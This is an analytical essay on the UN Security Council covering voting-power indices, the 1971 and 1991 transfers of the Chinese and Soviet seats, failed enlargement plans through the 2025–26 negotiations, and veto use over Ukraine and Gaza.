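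These figures depend heavily on the choice of index. The Banzhaf index, the main alternative, counts the coalitions in which a member could change the result by switching sides, regardless of the order of arrival. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, an article on a popular mathematics site, puts each permanent member at 16.7% on this measure, which leaves the ten elected members with about a sixth of the total. The same method applied to the old Council gives the five 90.5%, so their share fell by seven percentage points, to 83.5%. Both indices give the five most of the power, but the effect of the enlargement is trivial on the first index and modest on Banzhaf's.

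Both also simplify the Council in ways that matter:

- They allow only yes and no, but every abstention by a permanent member makes the elected members more valuable. If China and Russia abstain, the sponsors need six elected votes, where the calculation above assumes that four are enough. The plain index therefore understates what elected members can do.
- They treat every order or coalition as equally likely, as if Britain were no more inclined to vote with the United States than with Russia. O'Neill (1996) adjusted the Shapley–Shubik index for likely alliances, using votes in the General Assembly after the Soviet Union broke up. Permanent members with outlying views, such as China, came out especially strong, while states without a veto still had almost no power. He also pointed out that a state gains little from its own veto if a permanent member already votes the way it wants.
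- They leave out persuasion. Elected members can draft resolutions and talk a permanent member out of a veto, and none of that appears in a count of votes.

The index leaves out abstentions and persuasion, so it does not reliably show that the elected members have 2% of the influence. It is better at showing the importance of the veto, which the new states did not ask to change. Almost all the voting power it measures comes from the veto, and the number of elected seats makes little difference.

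### 1971: a new government in China's seat

When the People's Republic of China was founded in Beijing in October 1949, the UN already had a member called China, which Article 23 named as a permanent member of the Security Council. Two governments now claimed to be that member. The government in Taipei kept the seat for another 22 years while governing only Taiwan and some smaller islands.

The United States defended Taipei's position in the General Assembly. Through the 1950s it persuaded the Assembly each year to postpone the question of who should represent China. From 1961 it relied on a ruling that any change was an "important question" and needed two-thirds of the votes. This defence slowly weakened as the new states joined. In 1970 a majority favoured Beijing for the first time, but it was narrow and far short of two-thirds.

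On 25 October 1971 the United States asked the Assembly to apply the two-thirds rule again and lost by 59 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions. Taipei's delegation walked out. The Assembly then adopted resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution recognized Beijing's representatives as China's only lawful ones and expelled those of Chiang Kai-shek, the leader in Taipei. The 76 votes in favour were slightly more than two-thirds of the 111 votes for and against, although some governments might have voted differently if the American motion had passed first.

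The legal route mattered as much as the vote count. Taipei could have vetoed the expulsion of a member state, and it could have refused to ratify an amendment that gave its seat to another. The sponsors avoided both obstacles by treating the matter as a question of credentials. They argued that China had been a member all along and that the Assembly was only correcting a mistake about who represented it. The Americans reasonably objected that a government that had sat in the UN for 26 years was losing its place altogether. But the Assembly decides whose credentials it accepts, and no permanent member has a veto there.

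The Security Council followed the General Assembly's decision, and Beijing's delegate took the seat in November 1971 with the full powers of a permanent member, including the veto. Less than a year later, in 1972, Beijing used its veto to keep Bangladesh out of the UN.

Resolution 2758 does not name Taiwan. Beijing now cites it as proof that the UN regards the island as part of China, while the United States and some of its allies reply that the vote settled only who represents China.

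### 1991: Russia and the Soviet seat

The 1971 dispute was over which of two governments represented China, but in 1991 the Soviet Union itself ceased to exist. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that it no longer existed as a subject of international law. The Charter listed the Soviet Union by name as a permanent member of the Council.

On 21 December 1991, eleven Soviet republics meeting in Alma-Ata, Kazakhstan, agreed to support Russia in continuing the Soviet Union's membership of the UN, including the permanent seat. Three days later Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that Russia was continuing the membership and asked that the name "Russian Federation" replace the old one. The Secretary-General circulated the letter and no member objected. The nameplate changed without a vote in the Assembly or the Council.

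Other governments had good reasons not to challenge Russia's claim to the Soviet seat. Russia had about half the Soviet population and three-quarters of the territory, and other governments wanted one reliable state to take over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations, above all those on nuclear weapons. A formal vote would also have raised the question of why the seat should go to Russia rather than Germany or Japan, which Britain and France would not have welcomed either.

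Ukraine reopened the question in 2022. At the Council's meeting on 23 February, the night of Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, asked to see the legal advice behind the December 1991 decision. In December 2022, Ukraine's foreign ministry called on member states to remove Russia from both the Council and the UN.

Ukraine argues that the Charter gives the permanent seat to the Soviet Union, which has ceased to exist, by Russia's own signed declaration. On this view, Russia was a new state that had to apply for admission under Article 4, and because it never did, it has no right to an ordinary seat, let alone a permanent one.

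Russia's defence is that it is the same state as the Soviet Union, with less land. International lawyers call such a state a continuator, and they call a new state on old territory a successor. By this argument, Russia continues the Soviet Union as India continued British India after partition in 1947, when India kept its UN membership and Pakistan had to apply.

The comparison is imperfect, because Russia had signed a declaration that the Soviet Union no longer existed. When Czechoslovakia dissolved a year later, both halves applied as new members. Serbia and Montenegro tried to continue Yugoslavia's membership in 1992, but the Council and the Assembly refused to let them do so automatically. Agreement among the successor states seems to have mattered more than any theory of statehood, since the former Soviet republics had endorsed Russia's claim, while the other former Yugoslav republics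 had contested the claim of Serbia and Montenegro.

This is awkward for Ukraine, which was one of the eleven states at Alma-Ata. It can fairly argue that eleven governments had no authority to give away a seat that the Charter assigns. But every UN member then treated Russia as the seat's holder for three decades, and the argument that abstentions do not block resolutions rests on the same kind of long, uncontested practice. Ukraine's challenge is a fair criticism of how casually the transfer happened, but a much weaker case for removing Russia.

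The method used in 1971 would not easily get round this either. In 1971 the Assembly could choose between two delegations that both claimed to represent China, but nobody else now claims to be the government of Russia. Refusing Russia's credentials in the Assembly would also not by itself remove it from the Council.

### Seats by name

The protocol that brought the 1963 amendment into force reprints Article 23, which lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" among the permanent members. No later amendment has changed either name. Lawyers can accept this because the article assigns each seat to a particular state, and the arguments of 1971 and 1991 were about which government represented China and which state continued the Soviet Union.

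Power influenced who took the Chinese seat in 1971 and the Soviet seat in 1991. It was hard to keep pretending that Taipei spoke for the Chinese mainland, especially after Beijing tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and Russia was by far the largest Soviet republic. But no rule required anyone to measure a state's power. If the Chinese seat had depended on power, Taipei could hardly have held it until 1971. In the 1990s Russia's economy was far smaller than Japan's or Germany's, and there was no procedure for reviewing whether Russia still qualified.

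Nuclear weapons are not an unstated requirement for permanent membership, although all five members now have them. The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but did not gain a permanent seat as a result.

Listing the permanent members by name spares the Council a periodic contest over which state ranks fifth and which sixth. It also let the UN absorb the revolution in China and the collapse of the Soviet Union without leaving a permanent seat vacant. Neither change required a Charter amendment under Article 108, because each claimant could present itself as a state already listed. The People's Republic of China needed a majority of the General Assembly in 1971, and Russia needed only that no state object in 1991. Japan and India, however powerful, cannot take this route because neither can claim to be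 one of the five listed states.

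## 1997 to 2026: the enlargement plans that failed

Japan, India, Germany, Brazil or any African state can become a permanent member only through an amendment to the Charter. Between 1997 and 2005 diplomats drew up six detailed plans for enlarging the Council, and none came to a vote in the General Assembly. Some people blame the five permanent members for refusing to share their privilege, while others blame the states that want seats, and their neighbours, for failing to agree on who should get them. The best way to test these explanations is to look at where each plan stopped.

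### Germany, Japan and the Razali plan

The end of the Cold War reopened the question of permanent seats. *Реформа Совбеза ООН*, an article in the Russian business magazine Expert, traces the debate to the Council's first summit, in January 1992. It says the leaders of Japan and Germany both claimed permanent seats there, citing how much they paid into the UN, though Germany was not on the Council that year and made its interest known in the Assembly in September. In 1993 the Assembly set up a working group on enlargement, and according to Expert, diplomats came to call the resulting talks the UN's perpetual motion machine.

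The Clinton administration supported permanent seats for Germany and Japan. Adding only those two became known as the "quick fix". Its obvious weakness was that it would have given two more seats to rich industrial states and none to Africa, Latin America or the rest of Asia. It also offended Italy, which would have become the only large Western European country without a permanent seat. Italy's ambassador began gathering like-minded states, including Pakistan, Mexico and Egypt. They met over coffee at the Italian mission and became known as the Coffee Club.

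Razali Ismail, a Malaysian diplomat who was president of the General Assembly, proposed a broader plan in March 1997. It would have enlarged the Council from 15 members to 24 by adding five permanent seats without vetoes and four elected seats. Two of the new permanent seats would have gone to industrial states and one each to developing states in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Razali also proposed an unusual order of decisions. The Assembly would first adopt a framework resolution that named no countries, then choose the new permanent members, and only then amend the Charter. A state could therefore vote for the principle of enlargement without voting for a particular country, such as India or Germany.

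The Coffee Club attacked the first step, the framework resolution. The UN had 185 members, so an amendment needed 124 votes. But if the resolution needed only two-thirds of the states present and voting, and 30 states abstained or stayed away, it could pass with 104. The remaining states would then come under pressure to accept a plan that had never had the support an amendment requires. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred developing countries, warned in April against a hurried decision. That summer African leaders asked for two permanent seats with the veto, while Razali had offered one without it.

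The United States only partly supported Razali's plan. In July 1997 it accepted five new permanent members, including three from the developing world, but said the Council should have no more than 20 or 21 members, which left room for at most one of Razali's four elected seats. Razali's term ended without a vote on the plan. In November 1998 the Assembly resolved to take no decision on enlargement without the votes of two-thirds of all its members, so the plan's first step could no longer pass with fewer votes.

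### Two models and three drafts

Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, revived the subject after the Council split over the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He appointed a panel of sixteen former officials and diplomats, the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which reported in December 2004. The panel could not agree on one design and offered two. Model A added permanent seats without a veto, while Model B instead created a new class of four-year seats whose holders could stand for re-election. Annan asked governments to choose before a summit in September 2005.

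The Group of Four (G4), in which Brazil, Germany, India and Japan support one another's bids for permanent seats, drafted a resolution close to Model A. The Coffee Club, now called Uniting for Consensus (UfC), drafted one that added only elected seats. The African Union (AU) based its draft on the Ezulwini Consensus of that March, in which African governments opposed the veto in principle but agreed that every permanent member should have it as long as it existed.

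| Plan | New permanent seats | Veto for them | New elected seats | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razali, 1997 | 5 | No | 4 | 24 |
| Model A, 2004 | 6 | No | 3 | 24 |
| Model B, 2004 | None | – | 8 for four years, renewable; 1 for two years | 24 |
| G4, July 2005 | 6 | Not before a review after 15 years | 4 | 25 |
| African Union, July 2005 | 6 | Yes | 5 | 26 |
| UfC, July 2005 | None | – | 10, with re-election allowed | 25 |

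The G4 and African drafts were very similar. Both gave Africa and Asia two new permanent seats each, and Latin America and the Western group one each. They differed by one elected seat and over the veto.

### Why nobody called a vote in 2005

The UN had 191 members in 2005, 53 of them African. An amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of the members, or 128. If every African state withheld its vote, a draft could lose only ten of the other 138 states.

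The G4 had already lost more than that. The UfC draft had twelve sponsors, none of them African: Argentina, Canada, Colombia, Costa Rica, Italy, Malta, Mexico, Pakistan, San Marino, South Korea, Spain and Turkey. Without the votes of these twelve and the African states, the G4 could get at most 126 votes, two short of the 128 it needed. The United States and China also opposed the G4 draft, which lowered its maximum to 124.

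So the G4 needed African votes, ten fewer than the number of non-African states that did not support it. If 40 states outside Africa voted against it or abstained, it needed 30 of the 53 African votes. Even with every African vote, the African Union's own draft needed 75 votes from elsewhere.

In late July, ministers from the two groups met in London and appeared to reach a compromise. The African states would drop their demand for the veto, and the G4 would accept a Council of 26 with the extra elected seat. But African leaders met in Addis Ababa on 4 August and decided to keep demanding the veto. Without African votes, the G4 would have lost, and the defeat would have stayed on the record for years, so it had no reason to force a vote. The African and UfC drafts were even further from 128 votes. All three drafts expired with the session in September.

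African governments refused partly on principle, because a permanent seat without a veto would repeat the inequality they were complaining about. Rivalry among them was probably another reason. Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt were the most likely candidates for two seats, so at least one of them would miss out, and most of the other fifty states had little to gain from a hurried bargain. By demanding a veto, which the permanent members were almost certain to refuse, African governments could stay united without choosing among the candidates.

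China and the United States worked against the G4 draft as well. The Chinese ambassador told reporters that he had agreed with his American counterpart, John Bolton, to lobby against it. China mainly objected to a permanent seat for Japan. The United States wanted Japan to have one, but preferred "two or so" new permanent members to the draft's six. France co-sponsored the draft, and Britain supported it.

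In January 2006 Brazil, Germany and India resubmitted their draft without Japan, which was looking for a version that the United States could support. The draft did not reach a vote this time either.

The arithmetic has hardly changed since. An amendment needs votes from 129 of the 193 members. Africa now has 54 members, so a draft without African support can still lose only ten of the other 139. Anadolu Agency's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026) reported in September that UfC still has twelve members. Africa and UfC together have 66 votes, one more than they need to block any amendment.

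### What each kind of seat is worth

The Shapley–Shubik index, which showed how little voting power the 1963 enlargement moved, also shows why the veto was so hard to compromise on. In a Council of 25 that kept today's three-fifths rule, a resolution would need 15 votes. A member without the veto is pivotal if it casts the 15th vote and every veto holder is among the fourteen members ahead of it. There are 1,961,256 possible groups of fourteen. If only the present five have the veto, 92,378 of these groups include all five, and the member's index is 1/25 × 92,378/1,961,256, or 0.19%. If six new permanent members also have the veto, only 286 groups include all eleven, and the index falls to about 0.0006%.

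| Council | Each of the present five | Each new permanent member | All elected members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's 15 | 19.63% | – | 1.86% |
| 25, with ten new elected seats | 19.25% | – | 3.77% |
| 25, with six new permanent seats without a veto and four elected | 19.25% | 0.19% | 2.64% |
| 25, with six new permanent seats with a veto and four elected | 9.09% | 9.09% | 0.01% |

On this measure, the five would lose almost no power if the Council added permanent members without a veto, who would have exactly the same index as elected members. Giving new permanent members a veto would cut each of the five's power by more than half. A bigger Council would also make it harder for the five to pass a resolution they all support, because they would need ten votes from other members instead of four. Still, the index fits fairly well with what the five have said and done. Some of them support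 new permanent seats, but none seems ready to give the new members an immediate veto.

Even without a veto, a permanent seat lets a state stay on the Council without interruption. Africa has three elected seats for 54 states, so if they took strict turns, each would serve two years in every 36. A permanent member can build up knowledge, staff and favours over decades and never has to campaign. India, which last served in 2021–22, is campaigning for the 2028–29 term and has to beat Tajikistan for the only Asia-Pacific seat on offer, according to Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests*.

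### Talks without a text, 2009 to 2024

In September 2008 the Assembly moved the subject from the working group to intergovernmental negotiations (IGN), informal meetings open to every member. The negotiations began in February 2009. APP's *Pakistan calls for abolition of veto power, opposes new permanent UNSC seats* lists their five topics: the categories of membership, the veto, regional representation, the size of the Council, and its working methods and relations with the Assembly.

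The IGN has hardly been a negotiation, because it has never had a draft to bargain over. Diplomats normally put the disputed passages of a draft in brackets and trade concessions until few brackets are left. In July 2015 the Assembly's president circulated a compilation of the positions that states had submitted, which the G4 hoped to turn into such a draft. Eleven years later the Assembly still lists that compilation among the documents that should inform the talks.

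The G4 and most African states want more permanent seats and have pressed for a draft, though they disagree about the veto. UfC wants agreement on the principles first. A draft would show how many states support each option and could lead to a vote, so a group that expects to be outnumbered has good reason to delay it. UfC argues that a reform adopted over the objections of a large minority would not make the Council more legitimate. That is a fair point, but it also suits a group that is content with no new permanent seats.

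The United States changed its position in September 2022, when President Biden backed permanent seats for Africa and for Latin America and the Caribbean. Two years later his ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States supported two permanent African seats but that the new members would have no veto, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. This met Africa's demand for two permanent seats but rejected its demand for a veto, the issue over which the London compromise had collapsed in 2005.

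Days later, on 22 September 2024, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future at a UN summit. They promised to make the Council more representative, to treat Africa as a special case, and to redress the historical injustice done to the continent. They also agreed to work towards a single consolidated model for reform, but set no number of seats or deadline and left the dispute over permanent membership open. The Pact was the first agreement on Council reform by heads of state since the 1960s to go into any detail, but every group could accept it without giving up its position.

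### The round of 2025–26

Annalena Baerbock, a former German foreign minister who was then president of the General Assembly, opened the next round on 18 November 2025 (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). She had appointed the ambassadors of Kuwait and the Netherlands to co-chair the talks, and she asked governments to submit new models or improve their old ones.

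About 60 delegations spoke that day, and the United Nations' summary of the debate, *True Security Council Reform Crucial to Regaining Public Trust*, shows how many claims a plan now has to satisfy. Sierra Leone repeated the African demand for at least two permanent seats, with veto power if the veto is kept. Bahrain asked for permanent Arab representation. The Maldives wanted a rotating seat for small island states, and Italy, speaking for UfC, saw broad agreement forming on that idea. Venezuela, speaking for a group of states that includes Russia and China, warned against more seats for a region that already had too many, presumably the West. India's delegate said the format had "delivered nothing, adopted nothing and reconciled nothing".

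The African Union then submitted the model Baerbock had asked for. According to the United Nations, it came from the AU's Committee of Ten, the heads of state who handle Council reform. Open Magazine's *18 Years of Talks, No Reform* (2026) reported that the G4 ministers welcomed the model in September 2026 and repeated their support for permanent African seats. The G4's response matters because a joint G4 and African draft is the only one with an obvious route to 129 votes.

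#### The elements paper

In the meantime the co-chairs had written an "elements paper", which sorted the issues into convergences, where they thought states agreed, and divergences, where they thought states did not. India criticized the paper on 15 June. Most of what follows is India's account of it, as reported in ETV Bharat's *India Rejects Expansion Of Only Non-Permanent UNSC Seats* (2026).

India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, objected to how the co-chairs' paper judged agreement. He said that most members wanted more permanent seats, but the co-chairs had written only of "a significant number of delegations". They had listed more two-year elected seats as a convergence, although many states accept those seats only as part of a larger package. He argued that a convergence could simply be the view of the majority. But a majority of the UN is 97 states and an amendment needs 129, so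 India may still be far from winning even if it is right about the majority. Its objection to the paper's wording suggests that it does not have 129 firm supporters.

The paper also suggested "fixed regional seats". Judging from Harish's objections, each seat would belong permanently to a region, while the state occupying it would change. He replied that this would not add to the permanent category and that the occupants would act for themselves, not for their regions. He also thought that the idea could harm small island states and that it "confuses veto power with permanency". He pointed out that the Charter recognizes only permanent and non-permanent members.

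His point about representation seems right. If Nigeria held an African seat, it would vote as its own government instructed unless the African Union found a way to bind it. But the same objection applies more strongly to a permanent seat for Nigeria, because its neighbours could never replace it. Fixed regional seats would suit Africa's claim better than India's, because Africa has long argued that the continent as a whole lacks representation, while India is asking for a seat for itself.

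#### Pakistan's case

Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, argued the opposite in a session on the veto. He said the Council fails to act because permanent members misuse the veto, so adding vetoes would make matters worse: "The problem cannot be the solution." According to APP, UfC says that further permanent members would be "new centers of privilege". As a compromise, it offers a new class of seats with longer terms (three to five years, according to Expert), whose holders could run again. UfC currently proposes a Council of 27, with all twelve new seats elected.

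Ahmad's argument is strong against the African draft, which would have raised the number of states with a veto from five to eleven. It is much weaker against adding permanent members without a veto, because they could not block anything alone. He needs a separate objection to those members, and one is that they would not be accountable. They would never face re-election, so they would not have to care what other states think of them.

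His claim that more elected members would also "tilt the balance away from the permanent members" looks doubtful. In the table above, doubling the elected seats raises their combined share from 1.86% to 3.77%. The elected members could more easily block a resolution the five wanted, but they still could not pass one that any of the five opposed.

In October Harish, speaking for India, said that the last enlargement had strengthened the five, because the ratio of permanent to elected members went from 5:6 to 5:10. The five's share of the seats fell from nearly half to a third, but he is right in one sense. On the Shapley–Shubik index, a permanent member was about 91 times as powerful as a single elected member before the change and about 105 times as powerful after it.

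#### The July rollover and after

The co-chairs circulated a revised paper on 1 July. On 28 July the Assembly decided to continue the talks in its next session, a step known as a rollover. United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), a transcript of the meeting, records Baerbock reading out the founding decision of 2008 and all seventeen renewals since. India joined the consensus, but Harish complained that "there is no liberation in sight", comparing the talks' seventeen cycles to the births and deaths a soul must go through before liberation.

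China welcomed the decision. Its envoy called the IGN "the only legitimate platform" for reform and asked members to keep to the principle of consensus, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform* (2026). If every decision needs consensus, any state can stop the process, including the five and the members of UfC. India has also made this complaint, according to Press Trust of India's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"* (2026). The 2008 decision that set up the talks asked only for a solution with the widest possible political acceptance.

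In September, African presidents again asked for permanent seats. Magome's *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) reported their request for the Associated Press. Uniting for Consensus again opposed any new permanent seats. The new president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, intended to lead the reform himself, according to his spokesperson in IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026).

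At the 26 October session on the veto, Harish said that every permanent member of a reformed Council must have the veto for as long as the veto exists, and that new permanent members without it would be second-class. In 2005 India had been ready to wait fifteen years for it. The new position is very close to the African one, which should make a joint draft easier to write. It also moves India further from what the United States has offered, and a joint draft that included the veto might win 129 votes in the Assembly and then never come into force.

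In late September, the Russian newspaper Izvestia's *Масса вето* (Sevriuk and Kostina, 2026) reported that the first agreements were expected by the end of the year, with meetings on reform in December. By the third week of November the negotiators had announced none. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and, "as permanent members" of the Council, committed themselves to reforming the UN. Their declaration, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention Council seats or the veto. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

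### Where the five stand

| Permanent member | New permanent seats it supports | Conditions and objections |
|---|---|---|
| China | Special arrangements for Africa, without a stated number of permanent seats | Consensus in the IGN; more weight for developing countries; campaigned against Japan in 2005 |
| France | The G4 and two African states, as President Macron said in 2024 | Wants the permanent members to restrain the veto in cases of mass atrocity |
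| Russia | African representation; has also backed India and Brazil | No more Western seats; a compact Council; no loss of rights for the present five |
| United Kingdom | The G4 and Africa | A Council in the mid-twenties |
| United States | Two for Africa, under Biden | No new vetoes; the Trump administration stresses efficiency and accountability |

The UK government's *The UK remains a strong supporter of UN Security Council reform* sets out the British position. Britain and France have supported the G4 for about two decades, which is clearly in their interest. Their claims to permanent seats look the weakest of the five today, and fewer people would question why they are still on the Council if it made room for India and Germany.

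Russia has hardened its position on Germany and Japan. Gazeta.Ru's *В МИД РФ отказались поддержать расширение Совбеза ООН за счет ряда государств* (2026) reports that Kirill Logvinov, who heads the foreign ministry's department for international organizations, objected in September to permanent seats for Western states, and especially to bids from states the UN Charter defines as "enemy" states. The Charter's clauses on the enemies of the Second World War, chiefly Germany and Japan, date from 1945 and remain in the text, although the General Assembly called them obsolete in 1995. In October President Putin said that Russia supported permanent representation for Africa, but he did not say whether the new members should have the veto.

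It is not clear that the United States still stands by Biden's offer. Maya Nikolskaya, a Russian researcher quoted in Expert, treats it as current policy. But in a Council debate in October 2025, the American delegate focused on the UN's operations and accountability, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for urgent reform of the Security Council* (2025).

In their public statements, the five permanent members agree that Africa deserves more representation but disagree on nearly everything else. Britain and France support Germany and Japan, but Russia would refuse them, so the G4's plan could not come into force today even if it won every vote in the General Assembly.

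### Which explanation fits

| Plan | What stopped it | What the five did |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Japan only, early 1990s | Italy and other middle powers; developing states left out | The United States supported it |
| Razali, 1997 | The Coffee Club and the Non-Aligned Movement, over procedure and content | The United States accepted the permanent seats but not the size |
| Models A and B, 2004 | Claimants and their rivals each took up the model that suited them | No agreed position |
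| G4, 2005 | African leaders kept their demand for the veto | China and the United States lobbied against it; France co-sponsored it |
| African Union, 2005 | Too few votes outside Africa | Almost certain to refuse new vetoes |
| UfC, 2005 | The G4 and the African states wanted permanent seats | Never tested |
| IGN, since 2009 | No agreement to negotiate on a draft | China insists on consensus |

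The rivalry explanation fits this record better. Every plan failed before the permanent members could use their power over ratification. Without African support, the G4 draft would have fallen short of the 128 votes it needed even if China and the United States had stayed neutral. The plan to add only Germany and Japan also failed, even with US backing.

Even so, the five may share responsibility, because governments can abandon a plan when they expect it to be refused. African leaders might have dropped the veto more readily if the five had firmly promised to ratify a Council without new vetoes. No such promise existed in 2005, and China and the United States were telling governments the opposite. A permanent member can also support a plan at little risk when it expects the plan to fail. One expert suggests that the five can resist new members covertly as well as openly, and it would be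 hard to tell whether Britain's endorsement of the G4 was sincere or merely convenient.

The two explanations overlap on the veto. If the five refuse to share it, every plan for new permanent seats must create a lower class of permanent member, and the claimants then quarrel over whether to accept that. Part of the rivalry therefore results from the five's position, but UfC's opposition does not. Pakistan would object to a permanent seat for India with or without a veto, and Italy took the same view of a seat for Germany long before the Ezulwini Consensus.

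The 1963 enlargement, which the five ratified after the regions had settled their own dispute, supports the same conclusion. But it added only elected seats, so the same pressure might not work for permanent ones. UfC's plan would be the closest to a repeat, since it would require nothing of the five that they did not accept in the 1960s, but the G4 and the African Union are blocking it.

In *There is No New World Order Without a Reformed UNSC*, which refers to his Foreign Policy article with Zach Paikin, Parsi thinks the deadlock is loosening. In his view, Germany's defeat in the June 2026 election for an ordinary two-year seat makes its claim to a permanent one look weak, and he expects the five permanent members to allow reform once the Council comes close to collapse. He also cites an AI simulation he ran with Paikin, in which the G4 plan raised the average time to reach a decision from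 28.5 to 42.1 days and increased the use of the veto by over 60% across fifty years. These figures deserve little weight because nobody can check them against a Council that has never existed.

His point about Germany is better. If the G4 dropped Germany and Japan, Russia would lose its stated objection and China would lose its oldest one, and a plan for India, Brazil and two African states would be easier to defend as fair. But Germany and Japan would have no reason to support it, Pakistan would oppose it just as firmly, and the African states would still have to decide whether to accept seats without a veto.

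## Ukraine and Gaza: the veto since 2022 and the attempts to restrain it

The permanent members used their vetoes more often while diplomats argued over who else should have one. Vetoes defeated seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report. Much of the anger about this comes from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Russia stopped the Council from acting against its invasion of Ukraine, and the United States blocked demands for a Gaza ceasefire that its ally Israel opposed.

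### Russia's veto of February 2022

On 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began, the Council voted on a draft resolution by the United States and Albania. The draft deplored Russia's aggression as a breach of Article 2(4), the Charter's ban on using force against another state, and demanded an unconditional withdrawal. The sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII and softened "condemns" to "deplores", hoping that China would abstain.

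China did abstain, as did India and the United Arab Emirates. Eleven members voted in favour and only Russia voted against. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, chaired the meeting because Russia held that month's presidency. He called the draft anti-Russian and anti-Ukrainian, and complained that the West had ignored the people of the Donbas, where Russia had backed separatists since 2014.

Two days later, the same eleven members sent the matter to the General Assembly under a procedure called Uniting for Peace. That vote was procedural, so Russia could not veto it. On 2 March the Assembly demanded a withdrawal in much the same words, by 141 votes to 5, but Russia ignored it.

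The Assembly had more success when it asked for something that did not need Russia's cooperation. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage Russia had caused, and six months later the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, set one up in The Hague.

Support for Ukraine in the Assembly has since weakened. On the fourth anniversary of the invasion, 107 states voted for a resolution backing Ukraine's borders and an immediate ceasefire. Massoud (2026), in *UN General Assembly backs resolution for lasting peace in Ukraine*, described the Assembly as more divided than before. The United States, which had drafted the 2022 text, abstained and said some of the wording would distract from peace talks.

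In February 2025 the Council adopted an American resolution calling for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. Russia vetoed two European amendments that would have added references to Ukraine's territorial integrity and to a just peace in line with the Charter. Britain and France could have vetoed the resolution but abstained. AsiaOne's *On invasion anniversary, UN says Ukraine cannot be divided* says Russia's veto has left the Council unable to act throughout the war. That is almost right, but the Council could pass a resolution on the war once it contained nothing Russia objected to.

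### The American veto of November 2024

The war in Gaza began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 250 hostages. On 20 November 2024 the Council's ten elected members proposed a resolution demanding an "immediate, unconditional and permanent" ceasefire and repeating the Council's demand for the immediate release of all hostages. Fourteen members voted for it and the United States vetoed it.

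The American delegate, Robert Wood, said his government could not support an unconditional ceasefire that failed to free the hostages. The draft demanded their release but did not make it a condition of the ceasefire. The United States wanted that condition so that Hamas could not gain a ceasefire and keep the hostages. In March it had abstained on a resolution demanding a ceasefire for Ramadan, allowing it to pass.

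Three weeks after the November veto, the Assembly made almost the same demand by 158 votes to 9. The fighting went on until January 2025, when the United States, Qatar and Egypt brokered a truce between Israel and Hamas that broke down in March. Wood's defenders can say that negotiation did produce a truce, with hostages released, though his critics can reply that nobody knows whether a unanimous Council would have brought one sooner.

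| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council: Russian withdrawal, 25 February 2022 | 11 | 1 (veto) | 3 |
| Assembly: Russian withdrawal, 2 March 2022 | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| Assembly: register of damage, 14 November 2022 | 94 | 14 | 73 |
| Assembly: support for Ukraine, 24 February 2026 | 107 | 12 | 51 |
| Council: Gaza ceasefire, 20 November 2024 | 14 | 1 (veto) | 0 |
| Assembly: Gaza ceasefire, 11 December 2024 | 158 | 9 | 13 |

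### How many vetoes there have been

The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives these totals up to 7 April 2026:

| Permanent member | On peace and security | On UN membership | Total | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, including the Soviet Union | 105 | 51 | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 87 | 7 | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
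| China | 20 | 2 | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| All five | 260 | 60 | 320 | 88 |

Russia has cast at least two more vetoes since then and China at least one, bringing the total to at least 323. On 17 September both vetoed a draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran. On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara (Boston 25 News, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

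Published veto totals differ because some count each veto cast and others count each draft defeated. France, Britain and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts over South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, which counts as thirty vetoes but only ten failed drafts. Some totals also leave out vetoes of amendments. Of the four vetoes in 2025, only two defeated a whole resolution.

Russia has cast 62 more vetoes than the United States overall, but only 18 more on peace and security. Membership applications account for much of the difference. In the early Cold War the Soviet Union kept out Western-leaning applicants such as Italy, Ireland and Japan, sometimes vetoing the same one repeatedly. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has cast more than any other member since then, most often on behalf of Israel.

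Security Council Report and the table above both count 320 vetoes, but only by coincidence. Security Council Report's total runs to the end of 2025 and includes two vetoes from closed-door votes on the Council's candidate for Secretary-General, which the Soviet Union (1953) and the United States (1996) unofficially admitted casting. The table excludes those two but includes the vetoes China and Russia cast in April 2026 against a draft resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

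### Vetoes that end things

A veto can also end something the Council has already set up, if its mandate has an expiry date. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the experts who had monitored sanctions on North Korea for 14 years. The sanctions remained in force, but the experts had to stop monitoring them. The Western Sahara veto came a day before the mandate of a 35-year-old peacekeeping mission ran out.

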